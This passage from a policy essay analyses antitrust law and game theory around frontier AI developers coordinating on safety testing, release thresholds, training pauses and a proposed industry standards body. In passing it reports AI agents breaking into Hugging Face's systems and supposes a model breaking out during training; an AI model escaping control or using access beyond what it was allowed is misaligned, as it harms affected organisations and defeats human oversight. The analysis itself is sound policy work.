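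With AI, the two kinds of information are harder to separate. If Google DeepMind reports that its next model broke out during training last week, its rivals also learn that the model exists and roughly how far along it is. The companies could reduce the risk by reporting to an intermediary that removes such details, and by sharing the warnings with smaller developers too. Adding release dates or training budgets would increase it. In April, after reports that the same three companies were working together against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to comment on that case but said the division monitors such sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

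Now suppose the three companies write a common test for hacking ability and have outside auditors run it. Courts generally accept industry standards, but they would ask who wrote this one and what happens to a developer that fails it or refuses to take it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters that lacked their association's seal of approval, and the Court let the suit go ahead.

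The test would be much safer legally if independent experts wrote it, smaller developers could comment, and nobody had to pass it to do business. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft refused to host models that had not passed, the arrangement would look much like the gas companies' refusal. Developers should also negotiate the auditors' fees separately, since agreeing on them would be price fixing by buyers.

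In the third agreement, each company promises not to release a model above a set threshold for biological weapons until it has adequate safeguards. The legal outcome is uncertain. The companies would call this a safety standard, because it fixes no date or quantity and lets whoever builds good safeguards first release first. A plaintiff would say that three rivals have agreed on which products they will not sell. A court would probably weigh the agreement rather than condemn it automatically, but under *Professional Engineers* the companies could not argue that competition would otherwise push them into releasing dangerous models. They would have to argue that the rule improves the market, perhaps by assuring business customers that they are not buying a product that regulators will soon force off sale.

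The most important fact in that case might be who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If each developer decides for itself, the agreement restrains competition only mildly, but the promise is also weak. An independent auditor could make the promise firmer without giving rivals control. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind could vote on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, they would have power over a competitor's release date, which is very hard to defend. A threshold tied to a specific danger is also legally safer than one tied to general ability, because a rule against releasing models above a set overall score would limit what customers pay for.

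An agreed pause in training is the riskiest of the four. If the three companies promised each other not to train a larger model for six months, a court would ask whether the pause served a joint project or simply limited what they produced. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that simply limits output. The firm contrasts a collective slowdown with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view much more favourably.

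The companies could reply that courts should condemn a restraint automatically only after long experience with it, and no court has considered a pause in AI training. That argument is reasonable, but winning it might not help them much. The main benefit of a pause is safety, and under the 1978 decision the companies could not offset the lost competition with that kind of benefit. So the choice between automatic condemnation and the rule of reason, which Holland & Knight calls decisive for pacing agreements, may be less decisive for a pause.

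Some facts could still change the answer. A two-week pause while the companies fixed a flaw in software they all used would look like part of a repair. A pause required by statute would need no agreement. Agreeing to limit inputs would be no legally safer than agreeing to stop. Amodei has suggested that coordination could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A joint promise to buy less computing power might also expose the companies to lawsuits from sellers of chips and cloud services, who would lose business.

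### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Lehane saw no need for a waiver, but both may have been right, because they were probably talking about different agreements. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lehane's view fits agreements on incident reports and common tests, while Amodei's fits agreements on release thresholds and especially a pause.

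Lehane's example was the airline industry, Claims Journal reported. US airlines share safety data through a programme sponsored by the federal aviation regulator, and they still compete for passengers. But in 2015 the Justice Department opened an investigation into whether the four largest airlines had coordinated to limit the number of seats they offered. American and Southwest later paid to settle a lawsuit by passengers, without admitting wrongdoing. The airline precedent supports sharing warnings, but it gives little support to an agreement to produce less.

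Competition officials have mostly agreed with Lehane about the law but distrusted the companies' motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leaders wanted protection from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law deals with dangerous and untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit real collaboration on safety, so no exemption is needed, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.

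Kanter is right about flaws that a developer can find and fix in its own model. He is less convincing about pace, because a developer may slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same. His answer also doesn't help companies that want to agree on a release threshold, since they cannot know in advance whether a court would call their agreement real collaboration.

Stanley Woodward, who now oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that is right, at least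 some companies wanted much more than protection for sharing warnings.

Others share Ferguson's worry about moats. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an unsigned commentary, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when, or whether, a competitor's model can reach the market.

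The objection that agreements entrench the leading companies is stronger against some of the four agreements than others. It is weak against incident reports, unless the leaders keep the warnings to themselves. It is strong against an expensive common test, because OpenAI can pay for an audit more easily than a company with fifty employees. It may be strongest against a release threshold. Mistral loses control of most safeguards once people download its models, so a rule that demands lasting safeguards could close the market to it while barely affecting the companies that wrote the rule. A pause by the leaders alone would give smaller rivals time to catch up. It would entrench the leaders only if the smaller companies had to pause too, for example because Congress combined a waiver with a mandatory rule, which is the combination Ferguson objected to.

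### What the competition specialists said

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition specialists how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Nearly all of them opposed a congressional exemption, in answers the Chamber published without names.

One contributor opposed special treatment, arguing that the leading developers lack the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation that sets the rules in advance. Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. The most common view was that the rule of reason is adequate but the agencies should explain how they would apply it. One supporter of this view warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In the published answers, only one contributor accepted that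 an exemption might be suitable, and that contributor would have accepted guidance instead.

The sharpest disagreement was about *Professional Engineers*, the 1978 decision that arguably forbids weighing lost competition against safety. One contributor objected even to saying that existing law can approve a genuine safety agreement, because saying so invites officials to do that weighing. The contributor also thought that competition agencies have no expertise in it, and that if they accepted safety as an excuse, companies would soon cite other social benefits. The contributor still preferred guidance to an exemption, mainly because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute.

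The majority's position works well for incident reports and common tests, where guidance would explain law that is already favourable. It is much less useful for a pause. If the courts are not allowed to weigh safety against competition, the agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot make the agreement lawful. The contributor who wanted regulation has a better answer for a pause, since a legal duty to wait would apply to every developer without requiring an agreement between them.

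### Ways to lower the risk

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over waivers suggests. There are at least six ways to use or expand that room. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would protect the four agreements under US law.

| | Incident reports | Common test | Release threshold | Agreed pause | Effect on private lawsuits |
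|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Good | Good | Uncertain | Poor | May persuade a judge |
| Business review letter | Good | Good | Uncertain | Poor | May persuade a judge |
| Research and standards statutes | Partial | Good for the standards body | Poor | Poor | Can limit damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Good | Good | Good | Good | Provides a defence |
| Joint petitioning | Protects only the request for a law | Same | Same | Same | Provides a defence for the request |
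| Banks and Schiff amendment | Good | Fairly good | Fairly good | Fairly good | Provides a defence |

Agency guidance describes which agreements officials are likely to challenge. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the general American guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, already an FTC commissioner, dissented.

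In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on replacement guidelines. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as advice to companies on handling their own use of AI.

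Restoring the old guidelines unchanged would do little for the leading developers. Their safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly hold more than that between them. An update of the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which Woodward said the administration was considering, would be more useful because it could describe AI incidents directly.

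Companies can request a business review letter by describing a specific plan to the Justice Department in writing, and the department replies with whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Replies can take months, though in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about the coronavirus within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. This process would suit a common test well, because the companies could submit the actual rules and revise whatever officials disliked.

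The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research. Developers could therefore use the Act to protect a shared safety laboratory, but not a promise to stop training models outside it.

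The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only statute of the six that could plausibly cover a pause. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence requires them, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so a credible warning that AI agents might hijack large numbers of machines could qualify. But the President would have to want the agreement, which seems unlikely under Trump.

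Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws against truckers, even though they wanted to weaken a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore lobby Congress together for a mandatory waiting period, but they may not agree to stop training until Congress passes one. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that this was an illegal boycott because the lawyers had themselves restrained trade to get the law they wanted.

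### The Banks and Schiff carve-out

The most direct remedy is a statutory exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, submitted one on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The risks it covers are help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that reduces people's ability to oversee it or switch it off, AI that improves itself in ways that make these dangers likely, theft or secret development by hostile states, and weak protection against unauthorised access.

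One part of the exemption lets companies exchange information or assistance about such a risk in good faith. The amendment also covers exchanges meant to coordinate a delay or limit on the release, training or development of AI, although Claims Journal described the senators' proposal roughly as a narrow carve-out for sharing information. The companies would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval.

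The wording protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but does not expressly protect an agreement to delay. The duty to give notice of the "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that the drafters meant to cover both, though a plaintiff could argue that they covered only the exchange of information and assistance.

The companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange served any other purpose. That is manageable for a report about a security flaw but would be harder for a pause, because a delay that lowers a danger also saves the companies money, and a plaintiff would surely say that they paused to save money. The amendment states that the information-sharing part does not permit price fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but this statement does not mention the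 part on delays. Opponents of a waiver could fairly ask for it to cover delays too.

Ten days later the two senators introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, including "distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A software trade group that supports the bill compared it to the 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity threats, according to Capitol Releases. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for a House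 version.

It is unclear whether the carve-out will become law this year. Claims Journal reported on 15 September, citing one unnamed person, that the proposal was already part of the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though its headline says only that they "sought" one. Lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the bill in late November, when *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reported that they hoped to pass it by the end of the year. If the final text omits the exemption, its passage would then depend on the separate bill, which has only until January to pass.

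## Rivalry, trust and the incentive to defect

An antitrust exemption would let developers promise one another to slow down, but it would not give them a reason to keep the promise. A simple game shows why a company that wants safer models, and believes its rivals want them too, can still break a joint promise or refuse to make one.

### A game with two developers

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have promised each other that an outside evaluator will test every new model for thirty days before its release. For each model, a developer can hold (wait the thirty days) or skip (release the model early). The table gives illustrative scores for the four possible outcomes. The scores reflect everything a company cares about, including safety, sales and influence over how AI develops.

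| | Anthropic holds | Anthropic skips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds | 3 each | OpenAI 0, Anthropic 4 |
| OpenAI skips | OpenAI 4, Anthropic 0 | 1 each |

Each company does better if both hold than if both skip, so the promise is worth making. But if OpenAI expects Anthropic to hold, it gets 3 by holding and 4 by skipping, because it can win customers while Anthropic's model is still in testing. If it expects Anthropic to skip, it gets 0 by holding and 1 by skipping. OpenAI does one point better by skipping in either case, and so does Anthropic, so both skip and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

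More trust would not help, because OpenAI gains from skipping the tests even if it is certain that Anthropic will keep the commitment. The companies' concern for safety does not help much either, because a company that keeps the commitment alone cannot stop its rival from releasing an untested model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

### How quickly a rival has to notice

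Developers release new models several times a year, so if one breaches a shared commitment, the others can respond at their next release. Robert Aumann, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on repeated games, said in his Nobel lecture that such games can explain cooperation, trust and threats even among selfish players.

Suppose both companies hold until one sees the other skip, after which both skip for good. Whether this keeps them both holding depends on the discount factor, d, which is how much a point in the next round is worth now. If d is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points today. A company may have a low d because it is impatient or because it doubts that there will be a next round.

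A company that skips gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Discounted to today, those losses total 2d/(1 − d) points. Holding is at least as good as skipping when that total is at least one point, that is, when d is at least 1/3.

This assumes that the rival notices the breach after one round. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the skipper gains a point in each of those rounds before the losses begin. Holding is then at least as good as skipping only if d^k is at least 1/3.

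| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest d at which holding survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a round lasts a month, a developer with a d of 0.5 will keep its promise if its rival would notice a breach within one month, but not if noticing would take two. A more patient developer, with a d of 0.8, will keep its promise if noticing would take four months, but not five. It is hard to make a company more patient, but outsiders can make a breach easier to see. Cutting detection time from three months to one lets a promise hold between companies that discount the future more than twice as steeply.

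How long it takes to notice a broken promise depends on what the companies promised. Everyone sees an early release on the day it happens, whereas a developer that secretly trains a larger model than agreed might escape notice for months. A promise about release dates is therefore easier to sustain than one about training, unless outsiders can monitor the training.

Relying on retaliation has two problems. It harms the public, because Anthropic would punish OpenAI for skipping tests by skipping its own. The threat may also be hard to believe, because a company that cares about safety may not want to skip tests, and its rival may know this. Anthropic has already promised to host evaluators whatever its rivals do, so it cannot threaten to stop hosting them if OpenAI cheats.

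A developer may also expect its next model to decide the race, for example by speeding up the developer's research so much that nobody could catch up. Later rounds would then hardly matter, and even immediate detection of a defection would come too late. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate.

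### When an accident would hurt the skipper too

A developer that skips its tests risks having its model break into a customer's systems, which could lead to lawsuits and new regulation. Suppose this risk lowers the score for skipping alone from 4 to 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged. OpenAI would now rather hold if Anthropic holds (3 against 2), but would still rather skip if Anthropic skips (1 against 0).

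If OpenAI thinks Anthropic will hold with probability p, holding is worth 3p on average to OpenAI, and skipping is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding is at least as good if p is at least 1/2. Each company will therefore do what it thinks the other will probably do. If both expect the other to skip, both will skip, and each will think it was right about the other.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether 4 or 2 is closer to the truth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence are in roughly the position with the 2, because the race is so dangerous to both sides, and that even far from perfect checks on compliance could therefore make cooperation possible. The argument is weaker for companies, since much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on people who are neither their shareholders nor their customers. The Hugging Face break-in led to a federal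 demand for documents from OpenAI, but OpenAI might value a month's lead over Anthropic more than avoiding another such demand.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, generalize this calculation. They conclude that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more when all hold, lose less by holding alone, gain less by skipping alone, or lose more when all skip. For example, if large customers agreed to wait for tested models, a company that held alone might score 0.5 instead of 0. Each company would then need to see only a 1/3 chance that the other would hold, instead of 1/2.

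Their framework may also explain why drug companies do not compete by cutting safety. Regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it, so a company gains less from being the only one to skip safety work. A liability law for AI could therefore make a joint safety commitment easier to keep, even if the law did not mention the commitment.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they accept that later entrants often do better. They treat companies as motivated only by profit, which they consider a worst case rather than a realistic description. They also assume that a company either cooperates or does not, and that its rivals can tell which. In practice, a developer might run a required test badly without meaning to cheat. If its rival responds by abandoning the promise, one mistake can end the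 cooperation, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness.

### Why an announcement may prove nothing

Aumann's argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) suggests that a joint announcement may not be enough, even if each company only has to think that the other will probably hold. Suppose OpenAI secretly plans to skip. Its payoff is 2 if Anthropic holds and only 1 if Anthropic skips too, so it wants Anthropic to hold. It would therefore sign the same announcement as a company that planned to keep its word, and Anthropic would learn nothing from the signature.

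Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the objection with two tests for a message that doesn't itself change the payoffs. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The message "we will hold" fails both tests if the lone skipper gets 4, but only the second if the lone skipper gets 2.

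Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help people a good deal in reaching the better outcome. Listeners normally start from what words mean and then consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie, and people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin also considered two rival firms that agree to cut their output. That agreement also fails the self-signalling test, yet competition law forbids such conversations on the suspicion that they work, and experiments generally support that suspicion.

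Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement in a laboratory. When players announced their plans before choosing what to do, most pairs reached the better outcome. When players chose first and announced afterwards, the announcements helped much less. Farrell and Rabin were therefore right about people who talk before they decide, but a developer often signs a commitment after it has already made many of its decisions. If OpenAI promised to pause after booking the computing power for its next training run, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the promise on the grounds Aumann gave.

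### What would make an announcement credible

An announcement is more credible if the company making it gives something up. Suppose the lone skipper's score is 2, and OpenAI could persuade Anthropic to hold by first giving up 1.5 points, perhaps by delaying a finished model. If OpenAI then held, it would end up with 1.5, which is better than the 1 it would get if both skipped. If it then skipped, it would get only 0.5. A company that planned to skip would not make that sacrifice, so the delay would be evidence that OpenAI intended to hold, which a signature could not provide. Anthropic's own delay of its next training run may have sent such a signal, but only to rivals who believe that the run would otherwise have started in November.

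With outside evaluators, a rival no longer has to take a developer's word for what it does and can notice a breach sooner. The matched evaluator pledge does not yet provide these benefits, because the evaluators at OpenAI do not check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

Developers can also begin with small steps. If OpenAI and Anthropic first promised to wait three days instead of thirty, each would risk about a tenth as much. Each would still need to believe the other had at least a 1/2 chance of keeping the promise, because the gains would shrink too, but a wrong guess would do less harm. Each kept promise would give them more reason to trust each other before they tried a longer wait. A company could keep the small promises to cheat on the largest one, so the later steps would need faster checks.

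A developer could also promise to hold regardless of what its rivals do. If the lone skipper gets 2, this is a good way to start, because a rival that believes the promise does best by holding too. If the lone skipper gets 4, the promise lets the rival skip without fear of retaliation.

### Race models and experiments

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes no agreement between the teams. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing a lower safety level. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

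In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 1/2 with two teams and 4/5 with five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero with two teams and to 3/5 with five. The paper therefore recommends building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

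"Racing to the Precipice" also reports a surprising result: more information can increase the danger. If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the leader cuts its safety when it sees a rival close behind. This result counts against having evaluators publish everything. OpenAI may have hurried because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting whether a developer kept a rule without reporting how capable its unreleased models are.

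The model assumes that one team wins outright and that teams choose their safety level only once. But several developers have sold frontier AI systems side by side for years, and so have dealt with each other repeatedly. The model's warning applies best if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that the first company to reach that point stays ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or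 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that a rival's unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. The effect in the paper's title, that being ahead made players who had been playing safe less likely to take risks, was weaker. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both patterns need further testing because the researchers found them after their predictions had failed. The stronger one still fits the repeated game, in which each company copies the other's last observed choice.

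Another group had frontier language models play the same race. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), found that the models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so simulations with chatbots may be a poor guide to how executives would behave.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause between two countries, but its main mechanism would also apply to companies. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a side that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the paused frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated after two years. The two sides must spend more and more on monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause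 is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, but they add timing to the detection rule, because a breach that takes three months to discover might do little harm early in a pause and a great deal later. Rivals of similar strength also have less time to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, Gan's 12 months fall to 4.4, and OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to that case.

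### Developers outside the agreement

Every joint text so far has left out some capable developers. Suppose that while OpenAI and Anthropic are both holding, Meta releases a strong new model and takes customers from them, reducing each one's payoff from 3 points to 2. Suppose also that a company that skips loses nothing, because it has its own new model to sell. If a company that skips alone gets 4, the lowest d at which holding can be sustained rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If it gets 2, holding jointly is no better for a company than skipping alone, even if the companies trust each other completely.

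Open-weight models make this harder because anyone can download their weights and nobody can recall them later. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's own service or its partners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The estimates use an index that combines many tests.

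The simplest inference is that a joint delay can last about four months before outsiders catch up. That would leave room for a thirty-day test, but not for the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei wanted. There are several reasons to think the four months may be too low:

- Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.
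- Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though faults at the companies that host the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.
- The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, which is the more relevant figure for a promise about hacking risks.
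- Closed developers do not always release their best models, so their real lead may be larger than the public one.

A more basic objection is that catching up could take outsiders longer than the length of their lag. They are four months behind leaders who are still advancing, and they learn from what those leaders release. If the leaders stopped, outsiders would have less and less to copy as they got closer. This is why Gan's follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But Gan assumed that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Outsiders that do more of their own research would catch up faster.

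Four months could also overstate the lead, because the closest developer outside the agreement may not publish its weights. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to wait, they would have to worry about Meta first. Meta's Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in each, but about two months is a better starting estimate of the lead for that agreement than four.

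The type of delay also matters. If the signatories test every model for thirty days before release, their public lead shrinks by about a month in total, however many models they release, and they can keep training while they wait. A pause in training shrinks their lead more the longer it lasts. Signatories with a four-month lead could therefore keep the thirty-day rule for years, but a training pause of a year or more would probably need the main outsiders to join.

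The signatories could also agree that a pause ends when any outsider's model reaches a set score on an independent index. The pause would then depend on the signatories' joint lead and could hold back all of them, whereas Anthropic's condition about its own lead can hold back only one company at a time. The signatories would have to choose the index carefully, because an open model tuned to public tests could reach the score and end the pause before it was as capable as their own models.

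## A standards body run by the developers

If a joint pause is to end when an outsider's model reaches a set score, somebody has to run the test and announce the result. The companies could hardly leave that to whichever of them was keenest to resume. A thirty-day testing rule has the same problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each need to know that the other two had counted the days in the same way. A common institution could do this work, and with enough power it could turn their parallel pledges into a shared commitment. It would have four jobs:

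- Write a common measure, so that "a new model" means the same thing at every company.
- Inspect the companies, so that nobody has to take a rival's word.
- Decide who may join and who has to leave.
- Punish members that break the rules.

General principles are not enough for the first job. On 4 December 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended a reception at Buckingham Palace where King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." An inspector could not check whether a company had followed this principle until somebody defined "proportionate".

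Punishing breaches is the body's hardest job, and the earlier prisoner's dilemma helps to explain why. In that game a developer gains one point by skipping its tests, whatever its rival does. Suppose the body catches a breach with probability q and imposes a penalty of f points. Running the tests is then at least as good as skipping them only if qf is at least 1, so a body that catches half of all breaches needs a penalty of at least two points. But a developer that is free to resign will do so if the penalty exceeds the value of its membership, so f cannot be higher than that value unless members deposit money in advance or something else stops them from leaving.

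### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members fund and govern the non-profit, which publishes guidance on testing and safeguards.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to misuse or break into models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement focuses mainly on threats to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and hacking.

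This is useful because a company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn five others. But the Forum has no known power to inspect a member, demand a report or fine anyone. If Meta kept a discovery to itself, the other five might never find out, and if they did, they could do little more than complain or share less in return. Hugging Face was not one of the six, so the agreement did not entitle it to a warning when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

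A member that left would lose access to the warnings, but that access is probably worth less than a month's lead over a rival. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed at a follow-up meeting in December to coordinate on standards through the Forum. Two of them, Nvidia and xAI, were not among the six that signed the sharing agreement.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

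Demis Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in July 2026, a US-backed organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He expected the industry to pay for most of it, because it would need expert staff and a great deal of computing power. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

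The US government seemed interested too. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, and argued that its success would depend on its design.

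On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the further detail comes from unnamed people cited on 24 September in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Other outlets relayed that report, and one of them, The Next Web, stated that it had not verified it. The unnamed sources gave this account:

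- The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.
- They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
- It would operate without government oversight.
- They have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to be its chief executive, and have also sounded out Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.
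- They have not decided whether the body should test models itself.

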